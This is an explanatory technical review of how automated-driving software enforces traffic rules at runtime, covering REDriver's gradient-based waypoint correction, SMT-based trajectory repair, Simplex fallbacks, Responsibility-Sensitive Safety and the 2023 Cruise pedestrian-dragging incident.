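Their other defence is that the planner soon replaces the plan, so the effects of a change do not accumulate. The number of corrections they report suggests roughly 7 to 12 new plans a second. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the planner, similarly reports that the system could react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds. At that rate, a new plan arrives well before the car gets near the faulty waypoint at 8 seconds.

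But it never gets near the corrected waypoint at 6 seconds either. The waypoints at 0, 2 and 4 seconds are unchanged, so a control module that follows only the next part of the plan would drive as before. The correction affects the car only once the risky waypoint is close enough for the control module to respond to it.

Whether that is early enough depends mainly on speed. With θ = 10, a waypoint becomes risky when it is within 12 m of the line. A car that starts braking at about that distance can stop in time from up to 25 km/h with gentle braking (2 m/s²), or from up to 50 km/h with full braking (8 m/s²). The car in the example is travelling at about 20 km/h, so relying on later plans would probably work. At 90 km/h, full braking takes 39 m, so the correction would come much too late unless the control module looked further ahead.

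The next plan must also start from the car's corrected motion. A patent application on uspto.report describes a planner that starts each new trajectory from a point on the previous one and checks whether the control error is below a threshold. An enforcer placed after such a planner could slow the car slightly without changing where the next plan begins. The planner would then account for the correction only once the car had fallen far enough behind the plan.

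Fast replanning doesn't help with a three-second halt at a stop sign, because the car must stand still at every waypoint in those three seconds and changing one waypoint cannot ensure this. REDriver also builds its trace from the plan alone, so without the timer described earlier, it cannot count the seconds the car has already waited.

### What the tests found

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator. They chose three junctions where Apollo often broke Article 38, the Chinese rule on traffic lights, and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the car complied.

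| Setting | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| REDriver, θ = 0.0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| REDriver, θ = 0.1 | 78 | 24 | 45 |
| REDriver, θ = 0.2 | 85 | 85 | 46 |
| REDriver, θ = 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| REDriver, θ = 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| REDriver, θ = 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| REDriver, θ = 1.2 | 81 | 24 | 39 |

At the first two junctions, the best settings prevented nearly all violations. The enforcer worked better when it acted early. With θ = 0, it waits until the plan breaks the rule, and this helped in only a few more runs at the single-direction junction.

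These gains come mostly from getting the car to move. Apollo failed at both junctions because it was too cautious at a green light and sometimes stopped when it had room to pass. REDriver made it drive on, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. The experiment is weaker evidence that REDriver can make a car stop. The red-light scenario in the FixDrive comparison by Sun and colleagues is better evidence, since REDriver made the car comply in most runs.

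At the T-junction, the best result was 55 passes in 100 runs, up from 45. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, especially since 55 was the highest result across 13 thresholds. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a stop command to prevent an imminent collision. That command overrides the planned trajectory, so REDriver's changes to the plan had no effect in those cases. This priority seems right, since a car should not enter a blocked junction just because the light is green.

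### Why a threshold of 1.0 fails

Raising θ from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the passes at the single-direction junction from 96 to 35. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid plans score 1. REDriver changes every plan that scores θ or less, so at 1.0 it changed these valid plans too. The share of plans it changed rose from 3.6% to 42.6% at this junction and from 7.8% to 52% at the T-junction.

One likely source of these scores is the software's encoding of the traffic light as 0 for yellow, 1 for green and 2 for red. The score for "the light is not red" is the difference between the light's value and 2, so a car crossing on green scores exactly 1 under the red-light formula. With the worked example's threshold of 10, REDriver would pull waypoints back from a green light too.

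A threshold below 1 avoids this but makes the gradient much less useful at a red light. REDriver would then ignore the waypoint at 6 seconds and pick the one at 8 seconds, where the score of 0 comes from the colour of the light. The car can change its distance to the line but not the colour, and the smooth formula gives a gradient for distance of only about one trillionth, far too small to indicate a sensible correction. The full version of Article 38 has further clauses that may help, but no single threshold works well for this shorter formula. The cause is again that the formula mixes units, here colour codes and metres.

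### Speed, size of changes and untested laws

On a desktop computer, checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. That is about 4 to 6% of the time Apollo took to produce the plan. The average shift was also small, at less than 1 m for every threshold. The 7.7 m shift in the worked example is larger because its threshold is much higher than those in the tests.

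Across a wider set of laws, Sun and colleagues list 14 rules and sub-rules and count seven as enforced, meaning the car complied in more than half of the runs. The average share of compliant runs rose by 56 percentage points for traffic lights under Article 38, 44 for a speed limit, 35 for two other traffic-light clauses and 30 for lane changes. These figures somewhat overstate what a user could expect, because they use whichever threshold turned out best.

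Sun and colleagues attribute all seven failures to missing support in the simulator. The fog-light rule, for example, failed because the simulated car had no fog lights and ignored the command. Rules on overtaking, turn signals and warning lights also had no working test. The results therefore cover only part of the traffic code that REDriver can express.

### More reliable gradients

Later research has addressed several weaknesses of this approach. The first is that the smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(m)/a, where m is the number of values. With a = 10 and 100 values, the error can reach 0.46. If all 100 alternatives in an "or" or "eventually" score −0.3, the smooth score is 0.16, so a plan that violates the rule appears to satisfy it.

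Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-dSTL*, show that "until" tends to produce such ties. In their example, a robot arm must stay out of a person's reach until it has picked up a part. If the arm briefly enters that zone, every later pick-up time gets the same negative score, and the smooth maximum of those scores can be positive. In a simulated path-planning task, an optimiser using this maximum returned a path that broke the rule.

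REDriver is less prone to this error because it uses the exact score to decide whether a plan needs repair. But it uses the smooth score to calculate how large the change should be and to check that the change helped, so it could still accept a repair that achieves nothing.

Subtracting the largest possible error makes the smooth score safe, but the gradient then fades on long tasks. When Damera and colleagues lengthened the robot's task from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04. Their own method, which ignores every moment whose score is far enough from the worst, kept the share at 1, and its score never exceeds the exact one. A simpler remedy, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes as common practice in deep learning, is to increase the equivalent of *a* as the optimisation proceeds, so the final steps use a more accurate score.

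REDriver would still adjust only one waypoint if it had a better gradient. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses functions that spread the gradient over several relevant moments. An optimiser that adjusts the whole trajectory can use this information, but REDriver would discard most of it.

### Changing the whole plan

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts all intermediate waypoints together. The software keeps the car's recent positions and the plan's last waypoint fixed, then looks for a smooth path between them that stays close to the original. This took a median of 20.7 milliseconds and needed no detailed model of the car. The result weakens the argument that respecting the links between waypoints means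 rebuilding the planner.

Their results also suggest that inconsistent waypoints make driving worse. For one learned planner, 44% of the planned waypoints exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. Smoothing removed these violations and raised the planner's driving score in simulation from 23.1 to 39.6, although it moved the waypoints only centimetres relative to the human route. But the method contains no traffic rules. In the red-light example, only the last waypoint is past the line, so keeping it fixed would preserve the violation. A rule-based enforcer would have to move that waypoint first, then smooth the rest.

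Other methods apply the rule before the planner settles on a trajectory. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) gives an example in which every trajectory proposed by a learned planner runs a red light, so choosing among them cannot help. The paper's planner adds a penalty for the junction to the costs of a wide range of drivable trajectories and finds one that complies. This example is a single scene, not a measured success rate.

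*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv et al., 2026) uses gradients of driving rules during training, so the planner needs no repair step on the road. On a set of difficult simulated scenarios, the collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 out of 100. On a broader set, the car made less progress and the overall score fell slightly, from 82.70 to 81.37. The rules cover requirements such as clearance, lane boundaries and speed, but none requires the car to wait or to act in a certain order. Training also does not guarantee that a particular plan obeys the rules, so a runtime check would still be useful.

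### Learning when and how to intervene

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, criticise rule-based enforcers because experts must write the rules and tune the thresholds for each kind of situation. Their enforcer learns from failed simulator tests instead. A neural network first learns to recognise the states that preceded a collision and to respond with hard braking. It then learns gentler responses by trial and error.

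In 800 simulated test cases, this prevented 85% of one driving system's collisions and 76% of another's. It outperformed the best competing method, a rule-based enforcer, and its interventions were milder. Cheng and colleagues gave both systems perfect perception and tested only for collisions. Learning from crashes removes the need to choose θ, but it leaves no explicit rule that people could check to see whether the car will wait 3 seconds at a stop line.

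*AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses the problem that each new plan can undo the last correction. Once a recovery trajectory passes its checks, the software commits to it and advances along it as the car moves, instead of starting again at every control step. This lets a correction with several stages, such as braking, waiting and setting off, continue across planning cycles. The software still checks for new hazards and can interrupt the manoeuvre.

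## Repairing a plan by branching off at the last workable moment

REDriver moves one waypoint and leaves the later ones where they were, so a repaired plan can still end beyond the stop line. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the last part of the plan. Their software finds the time-to-comply, the last time step at which the car can still leave the planned trajectory and satisfy the rule. It keeps the trajectory up to that step and calculates a new one from there. They say that keeping the first part leaves less to calculate, and that a car that keeps switching to entirely new plans can confuse other road users.

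*Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repairing using Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Lin and Althoff, 2022) introduced the method for motorway rules. The method repaired over 95% of more than 1,000 rule-breaking trajectories recorded on German motorways. The newer version also covers junctions and accepts every STL operator, including the nested ones in the stop-line rule.

### Splitting the rule into alternatives

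A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds if A is false or B is true. Before the drive, the software uses this to split the stop-line rule into five alternatives. A plan complies if any one of them is true from its first time step to its last.

| Alternative | Score in the original plan |
|---|---|
| one time step earlier, the line was not in front of the car | −0.001 |
| the line is in front of the car | −0.968 |
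| no stop sign applies | −1.000 |
| a traffic light governs the junction | −1.000 |
| the car has already stood behind the line for 3 seconds | −0.970 |

The scores are model predictive robustness values, which are based on a share of sampled futures. They come from a scene recorded at a German junction, in which the original plan crosses the line at step 15 (3.0 seconds) without stopping. All five scores are negative, so all five alternatives are false. A score near zero means the alternative could easily become true.

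The split version is stricter than the original rule, which lets different alternatives cover different moments. Suppose a plan has the car wait for 3 seconds and then cross the stop line. The line is in front of the car while it waits, and the car has completed its stop when it crosses, but neither condition holds throughout, so the split version rules out a lawful plan. Lin and colleagues accept this because a car rarely changes manoeuvre several times within a few seconds. The loss is small at a stop line, since the repaired plan keeps the car behind the line to the end and a later plan can let it cross.

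### A first proposal that concerns the past

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true. Here it proposes which alternative to satisfy, starting with the one whose score is closest to zero. A second program then checks whether the car can drive that way. Computer scientists call this combination satisfiability modulo theories.

In the stop-line scene, the solver first proposes that the line was not in front of the car one time step earlier. This proposal's score is probably so close to zero because almost every sampled future from just before the line crosses it. No manoeuvre can change where the line was a moment ago, so the second program returns a time-to-comply of minus infinity, and the software adds a clause to the formula to exclude this proposal. On the second attempt, the solver proposes that the line stays in front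 of the car, which the car can achieve by stopping.

A wasted attempt adds little time, since the solver takes only about 30 microseconds on average. Wasted attempts are also unusual. For the safe-distance rule, the solver averaged 1.08 attempts per repair, and the average repair took 127 milliseconds. With the older robustness margins used in 2022, those averages were 1.13 attempts and 157 milliseconds.

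### Finding the branching point

Computing the exact time-to-comply would require testing every possible sequence of accelerations and steering movements. The software instead tests a few extreme manoeuvres, which it chooses according to the kind of condition that has to change.

| Manoeuvre | Conditions it can change |
|---|---|
| full braking | position along the road, speed |
| full acceleration, then holding the maximum speed | position along the road, speed |
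| full steering to a set sideways offset or change of direction | sideways position, such as the lane |
| holding the current speed | acceleration, such as abrupt braking |

For each manoeuvre, the software looks for the latest step at which the car can start it and still avoid a violation, using what Lin and Althoff describe as a binary search. The software simulates a car that follows the plan to a step halfway through the search range and then starts the manoeuvre. If the monitor finds no violation, the search continues among later steps; otherwise, it continues among earlier ones. With 16 possible steps, about four simulations are enough. In the stop-line scene, full braking works up to step 12 (2.4 seconds), which becomes the branching point.

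Binary search is reliable only if a manoeuvre that works from one step also works from every earlier step. This is true of braking for a stop line. At a junction, however, a car that accelerates too early may meet another car it would otherwise have passed behind.

### Filling in the rest

From the branching point onwards, the software calculates reachable sets, each containing the states, such as positions and speeds, that the car can reach by a given time while satisfying the chosen alternative. Suppose the car in the stop-line scene is 5.2 m from the line at the branching point, travelling at 9 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s². These figures are illustrative, but they fit the steps reported for the scene. The limits on the car's position are then as follows.

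| Time after branching (s) | Shortest distance travelled (m) | Longest distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 2.96 | 3.84 |
| 0.6 | 3.96 | 5.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 5.06 | 5.20 |

The car must end up in a strip 14 cm long, which leaves very little to search. If a set is empty at any step, the software immediately drops the proposal and requests another from the solver.

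An optimiser then looks for a trajectory that stays within these limits at every step, with as little acceleration and jerk as possible. Lin and colleagues state the problem in convex form, so it is quick to solve and any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall.

The reachable sets are slightly too large on purpose, so that they include every compliant trajectory. This means the optimiser can produce a trajectory that breaks the rule slightly. The monitor therefore checks the finished trajectory, and the software returns it only if it passes.

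### Repair compared with replanning

Lin and colleagues compared repair with two methods that plan a whole new trajectory. Mixed-integer optimisation turns the rules into constraints and uses yes-or-no variables for logical choices such as "or". A sampling planner generates many smooth candidate trajectories and checks them in order of cost until one passes. The times in the table come from one recorded scene per row, and the success rates from 150 randomly selected scenes.

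| | Repair | Mixed-integer optimisation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: safe distance and speed limit | 127 ms | 1,708 ms | 1,408 ms |
| Time: stop line | 88 ms | 699 ms | 218 ms |
| Time: priority | 193 ms | 2,401 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success: safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Success: stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Success: priority | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

Only repair fits into a 200-millisecond replanning cycle in all three scenes. Across the 150 scenes, repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds, running in Python on a single thread of a server processor. A faster programming language would reduce these times, but the computer in a car also runs other software.

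On the motorway, the three methods succeed almost equally often, so repair's advantage there is speed. At junctions, repair also succeeds far more often, but some of that gap comes from the particular replanners tested. The mixed-integer method can handle only convex shapes, so Lin and colleagues had to use a larger polygon enclosing the area where two lanes cross. The enlarged area often left no permitted trajectory. A replanner that represented the area exactly might do much better.

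The sampling planner's cost function penalises hard braking, so the planner leaves until last the trajectories that would solve the problem. In the priority scene, none of its first 270 candidates complied, and it found a solution only when the number was raised to 5,508. Its computation time also rose as a collision came closer, whereas the repair method became faster because smaller reachable sets left less to search.

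### In the simulator and on the road

Each recorded scene tests a single plan. In the CARLA simulator, Lin and colleagues ran the repair software in a loop with a planner and predicted the motion of other road users by assuming constant acceleration. Besides the three-second halt described earlier, they tested a left turn across oncoming traffic. The planner tended to break the rule again in each cycle, but successive repairs made the car give way.

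The road test used EDGAR, a Volkswagen T7 Multivan that the Technical University of Munich has equipped for automated driving. Its planner did not consider any formalised traffic rules. With the repair software running, the van stopped just before a marked stop line and then drove on.

The car waited about 5 seconds, although the rule required only 3. Lin and colleagues explain that processing the sensor data put a heavy load on the computer, which slowed planning, monitoring and repair. The car can leave only after a cycle in which the monitor registers the completed stop and lets the planner's trajectory through. The extra 2 seconds equal ten cycles of the intended length.

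Lin and colleagues mention that a shorter waiting time in the formula or more efficient software could compensate for the delay. Shortening the waiting time would be risky, because the van would leave too early when the computer was less busy. The delay did no harm while the van was standing still, but it could do harm on the approach. In the stop-line example, a car at 9 m/s covers 4.5 m in half a second, most of the 5.2 m it has left for braking.

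This was a demonstration at one stop line, so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that the method can work with real sensors and a real controller.

### Is it better to branch late?

Branching late keeps as much of the original plan as possible. Lin and colleagues also cite system designers' preference for safety systems that intervene as late as possible. To test the idea, they ran the same software with the branching point fixed at the start of the plan. The jerk cost is the sum of the jerk over the whole trajectory, and a lower cost means a smoother trajectory.

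| | Branching late | Branching at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit: time | 120 ms | 179 ms |
| Safe distance and speed limit: jerk cost | 123.7 | 160.9 |
| Stop line: time | 91 ms | 115 ms |
| Stop line: jerk cost | 90.6 | 102.2 |
| Priority: time | 181 ms | 117 ms |
| Priority: jerk cost | 34.1 | 27.2 |

Branching late was faster and smoother for the first two kinds of violation, but branching at the start took about a third less time for priority rules. So few trajectories comply with priority rules that searching for the last workable moment takes more time than it saves. Lin and colleagues regard the difference in smoothness for these rules as insignificant and leave open which branching point is best.

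Branching at the start in effect replans the whole trajectory, yet it took only 115 milliseconds for the stop line. Most of the speed advantage over the two replanners therefore seems to come from the solver, the reachable sets and the convex optimiser, and only a little from keeping part of the plan. Lin and colleagues' test of replacing the reachable sets with a random search supports this. The average time for the stop line rose from 91 to 492 milliseconds, and the priority repairs all exceeded the one-second limit.

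The jerk cost doesn't measure how hard the car brakes. In the stop-line example, the car starts the plan 26.8 m from the line. Braking at 1.5 m/s² from the start would be enough, but if the car waits until the branching point, it needs 7.8 m/s².

Frequent replanning doesn't make this stop gentler if the planner keeps ignoring the line. The repair software postpones braking in every cycle until the last workable moment, just as the enforcer described earlier changes a command only when it has to. By then a wet road, a late repair or a small error in the measured distance is enough to put the car over the line.

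As a remedy, Lin and colleagues suggest assuming tighter limits on the car's movements when calculating the time-to-comply. If the calculation limited braking to 3 m/s², the car in the example would have to branch off at step 7 instead of step 12, but it could still brake harder if necessary.

### Compliant plans and missed repairs

Trajectory repair is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is correct, because the final check discards any plan the monitor rejects. A mistake at an earlier stage can still make it miss a valid repair. The method is not complete, meaning that it doesn't always find a repair when one exists. When the solver runs out of proposals, the software reports that no repair exists, even though there may be one.

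Some failures were unavoidable because the recorded driver was already in a state from which no trajectory could comply with the rule. Others came from the stricter split version of the rule or from reachable sets that were too large.

Oversized sets are mainly a problem for priority rules. Under the rule that Lin and colleagues used, if the ego vehicle is in the area where the two paths cross, it must not force the other vehicle to brake, and the other vehicle must not enter that area within the next second. If the other vehicle is there first, the ego vehicle must stay out for at least half a second. The crossing area often lies at an angle to the ego vehicle's path, so limits measured along that path fit it poorly. The optimiser may then choose a trajectory that clips a corner of the area, and the final check rejects it.

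Repair can also produce a worse plan than replanning from scratch. It keeps the first part of the original plan, and the solver stops at the first alternative that works, even if another would get the car to its destination sooner.

The soundness guarantee covers only the length of the plan. A repaired plan can end too close to a stop line for the car to brake in time, because the method, unlike Baird and Coogan's filter, does not require plans to end in a persistently safe state.

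### When the forecast depends on the repair

The final check also relies on a forecast of what other road users will do. This forecast can determine which repair the software chooses for a lane change, though it hardly matters for a stop line.

Wang, Lin and Althoff (2024), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Repair in Compliance with Formalized Traffic Rules*, give the example of a car that comes too close to a slow vehicle ahead while another car drives in the lane to the left. If the software predicts that the other car will carry on, a lane change would break the safe-distance rule, so the repair is to brake. If it predicts that the other driver will slow down and make room, the lane change complies.

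Their software predicts a separate reaction to each candidate repair. It assumes that the other driver minimises

(1 − c) · (driver's own cost) + c · (ego vehicle's cost)

where the costs cover lost speed, discomfort, closeness to other vehicles and distance still to travel. The courtesy factor c is 0 for a driver who considers only themselves and 1 for one who considers only the ego vehicle. The software starts with a guess of 0.5 and updates it by watching how the driver behaves.

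In one simulation the true value was 0.3. After 1.7 seconds the estimate had fallen to 0.33, and the lane change no longer complied. A second repair made the car brake and steer back into its own lane. In a similar test at a junction, the car gave way instead of entering first as planned.

Over many random variations of these two scenes, software that predicted other drivers' reactions repaired 97.2% of the plans, compared with 91.6% for software that did not. However, the simulated drivers chose their reactions using the same formula the software used to predict them. Real drivers are less predictable, and a wrong prediction leaves less room for a second repair. Making room for the lane change also raised the other driver's cost by 45.5%.

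Wang (2026), in *CARVE*, replaces the prediction with a limit on what the ego vehicle may ask of others. The limit is a reduction in speed:

largest request = β · (the most speed the other driver could lose in 5 seconds)

The factor β is 0 for drivers who have priority, 0.5 for drivers with equal duties and 0.8 for drivers who have to yield. If another car is travelling at 10 m/s and could stop within 5 seconds, the ego vehicle may count on a driver with equal duties to slow by up to 5 m/s, but may not count on any slowing from a driver with priority.

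In 589 recorded conflicts, repairs that changed only the ego vehicle's driving resolved 35.8%, and repairs that could also include requests to other drivers resolved 98.6%. Wang selected conflicts that human drivers had later resolved themselves, so the first figure is not a general success rate. When a repair includes a request, acceptance means only that the request is permissible. If the other driver doesn't comply, the ego vehicle needs a fallback.

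### Repairing the plans of neural networks

Trajectory repair needs only the planner's output, so in principle it also works with a learned planner. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the plans of existing neural networks without retraining them. The software recalculates the whole 3-second plan instead of branching off partway through. It starts from eight typical manoeuvres, such as braking, following the original plan or swerving, and improves each one. It then discards any result that comes too close to another road user's predicted position and carries out the best remaining one.

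On 220 simulated routes with the learned planner VAD, the correction reduced collisions from 117 to 97, even though the car completed more of each route on average (72%, up from 56%). The correction took about 100 milliseconds, on top of the planner's 132.

Hu and colleagues also tested more cautious forecasting. The software normally checks only the most likely movement of each road user. When it had to keep clear of every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of situations without any acceptable candidate rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

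The software contains no rule about stopping or waiting, and it rewards progress along the route. Without that reward, the number of collisions on 36 of the routes fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed 15 routes instead of 22. At a stop line, the same reward would favour driving on. Lin and colleagues supply the missing rules, but they tested their method with conventional planners.

The learned planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* penalises trajectories that run a red light, and a rule monitor can supply such penalties. The planner then blends the candidate trajectories, giving heavily penalised ones little weight. This makes a violation less likely, but the blended trajectory would still need a final check.

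Other researchers use corrections to train the planner. *RefineDrive* (2026) finds the first moment at which a plan leaves the drivable area, much as Lin and colleagues find the time-to-violation. It then trains the planner on the nearest workable trajectory from a collection of human driving. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a planner to revise its own unsafe actions at each planning step, so far only to avoid collisions. Neither gives the guarantee that comes from checking each plan before the car drives it.

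*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) argues that existing runtime correction methods pay little attention to whether the original planner can cope with the state in which a correction leaves the car. This seems especially likely to be a problem for late branching. For example, the planner may have to start its next plan with the car braking almost fully a few metres before a stop line, a situation that is rare in the ordinary driving it was trained on.

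## When no sequence satisfies every rule: fallback manoeuvres and ranked rules

A repair can fail because no compliant trajectory exists or because the software does not find one in time. The car is still moving in either case, so engineers usually prepare a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in lane. Sometimes every available sequence breaks a rule, and the software needs a way to decide which rule to break.

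### Switching to a simpler controller

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes it as having an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. In a car, the advanced controller is the nominal planner, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. The baseline controller is simpler and puts safety first. The decision module lets the planner drive as often as possible and switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical. Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance.

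A safety proof then needs to cover only the baseline controller, the car's motion and the switching condition. The planner can work in any way, provided that the switch happens while the baseline controller can still keep the car safe.

If the planner regains control as soon as the gap is large enough, it may close the gap again at once, and the planner and the baseline controller could alternate forever without finishing the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues therefore require a larger margin for handing control back to the planner than for taking it away. To prove that the manoeuvre ends, they also add a counter or a timer. After a set number of switches, or a set time, the baseline controller keeps control until the manoeuvre is finished.

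The simplest baseline controller is an emergency brake. It needs no forecast or route, and from 50 km/h it stops the car in about 12 m. But it does not account for the traffic behind, and it may stop the car on a level crossing or in the middle of a junction.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a more precise fallback called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each RSS rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum distance, with a "proper response" that the car must carry out when the condition fails.

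Since no car can rule out every collision, RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes one, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, and r is the ego vehicle's response time. During that time, it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than c.

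Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with r = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The distance is

30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 m

The safe-distance formula from Maierhofer and colleagues requires 11 m for the same two cars. It assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking, whereas under these RSS values the ego vehicle need only brake half as hard as the car ahead. With b = 8 m/s², the RSS distance falls to 39 m. If c were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 159 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

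When the distance becomes too short, the car may drive in any way that stays within the acceleration limit during the response time. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is inductive. The distance must become unsafe before any collision can happen, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the car to complete the whole response. The car therefore either restores a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

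RSS also avoids contradictory commands. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each surrounding vehicle and obeys the strictest one. The limits can all be met together because no response requires the car to speed up. A duty to accelerate when someone approaches fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. RSS has no such duty and makes the driver behind responsible for keeping their distance.

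The guarantee is weaker when two cars drive towards each other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that both share the responsibility and have to brake. The guarantee fails if the oncoming driver doesn't respond. With the same parameters, two cars at 50 km/h need 93 m between them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that proper responses can also be quite harsh for passengers.

### A safe stop kept in reserve

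RSS works out its response from a formula. On roads with bends, parked cars and crossing traffic, software can instead prepare a particular escape route for each plan. This is a fail-safe trajectory. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory.
2. The planner proposes what to do until the next replanning step.
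3. The software appends a fail-safe trajectory that starts where this short stretch ends and leads to a safe state.
4. It checks the whole sequence. If the sequence passes, the car drives the short stretch and the procedure starts again.
5. If it fails, the software shifts the proposed acceleration step by step towards the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. In the worst case, the car follows that trajectory.

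Because the car never gives up one verified escape before it has another, the procedure provides recursive feasibility.

The harder a car may brake in an emergency, the faster it can drive normally. Suppose a car can see 40 m of clear road before a bend that may hide a stationary obstacle, and that it replans every 0.2 seconds. If the fail-safe trajectory brakes at 2 m/s², the car may drive at up to 44 km/h. At 4 m/s² it may drive at up to 62 km/h, and at 8 m/s² at up to about 85 km/h. Harder braking also makes any fallback rougher, so the 2018 paper used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

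*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the same idea into software that chooses among several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. One check tests whether the planned trajectory is drivable and obeys traffic rules. Another tests whether the fail-safe trajectory avoids every area that other road users could occupy in the worst case. As described, the software checks only the planned trajectory against traffic rules, so a fallback could avoid collisions and still break those rules. A full stop is also not always a safe state, according to the 2018 paper.

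### Chaining responses to reach a stopping place

On a motorway, a car that has to stop should leave the traffic lanes first, which requires several manoeuvres in the right order. Goal-aware RSS splits the task into smaller scenarios, each with its own subgoal, safety condition and proper response. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the example of pulling over to a fixed point on the shoulder. In the last scenario, the car is already on the shoulder and holds its speed for a calculated time before braking gently. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from the stopping point, would hold its speed for 3.5 seconds and then brake at 2 m/s² for 5 seconds.

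Each piece must end in a state from which the next can start. Eberhart and colleagues prove that each one does, using a logic for programs that control moving objects. Their proof assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, which they often won't. Eberhart and colleagues therefore add ordinary RSS as a second fallback, which takes over if another vehicle changes speed. RSS prevents a collision but does not guarantee that the car reaches the stopping place.

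They tested the combination in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. No collisions occurred, and the car reached the shoulder in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, the car was accelerating to merge ahead of another vehicle when a third vehicle braked for half a second. The car braked in its own lane, then resumed the merge and reached its stopping point. In another run, the third vehicle braked for 2 seconds. By then, merging ahead of the other vehicle was no longer safe, so the car slowed and merged behind it.

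Eberhart and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, and the proof assumes that nobody hits the car from behind. But the example shows why a fallback sometimes has to change partway through, since the first merge became unsafe 2 seconds after it began.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her beneath it for about 6 m, reaching 12 km/h, according to a January 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

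Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, filed in November 2023 for 950 vehicles, explains why the car moved again. The collision-detection software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. The technical analysis in the commissioned report adds that a side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her after the impact.

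Braking, stopping and clearing the lane are all reasonable fallbacks, and an enforcer that judged each one separately could have approved all three. The harm came from carrying out the third after this particular collision. A temporal rule could forbid the sequence:

G( collision_occurred ∧ in_standstill ⇒ ( in_standstill W surroundings_cleared ) )

After any collision, a car that has stopped stays still until a person or system has established that it is safe to move. The rule deliberately covers every collision, because if it covered only collisions with pedestrians, the wrong classification would have kept it from applying. As a result, a car with only a scraped door will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily. That seems acceptable at city speeds, where an unnecessary wait usually lasts minutes, but much less so on a motorway.

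### AutoAgent0: recovery manoeuvres that can be interrupted

A fallback that only brakes can leave a car stuck. *AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, surrounds a learned planner with software that looks for a way out. It works as follows:

1. A separate detector builds its own description of the scene from cameras, lidar and radar.
2. A rule-based verifier scores the planner's proposed trajectories and rejects those below a threshold.
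3. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model examines the front-camera images and the reasons for rejection. It chooses from fifteen manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle.
4. Conventional software generates versions of this manoeuvre with different speeds and sideways distances, and the verifier checks each one.
5. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to three times in total. If nothing works, the car brakes.

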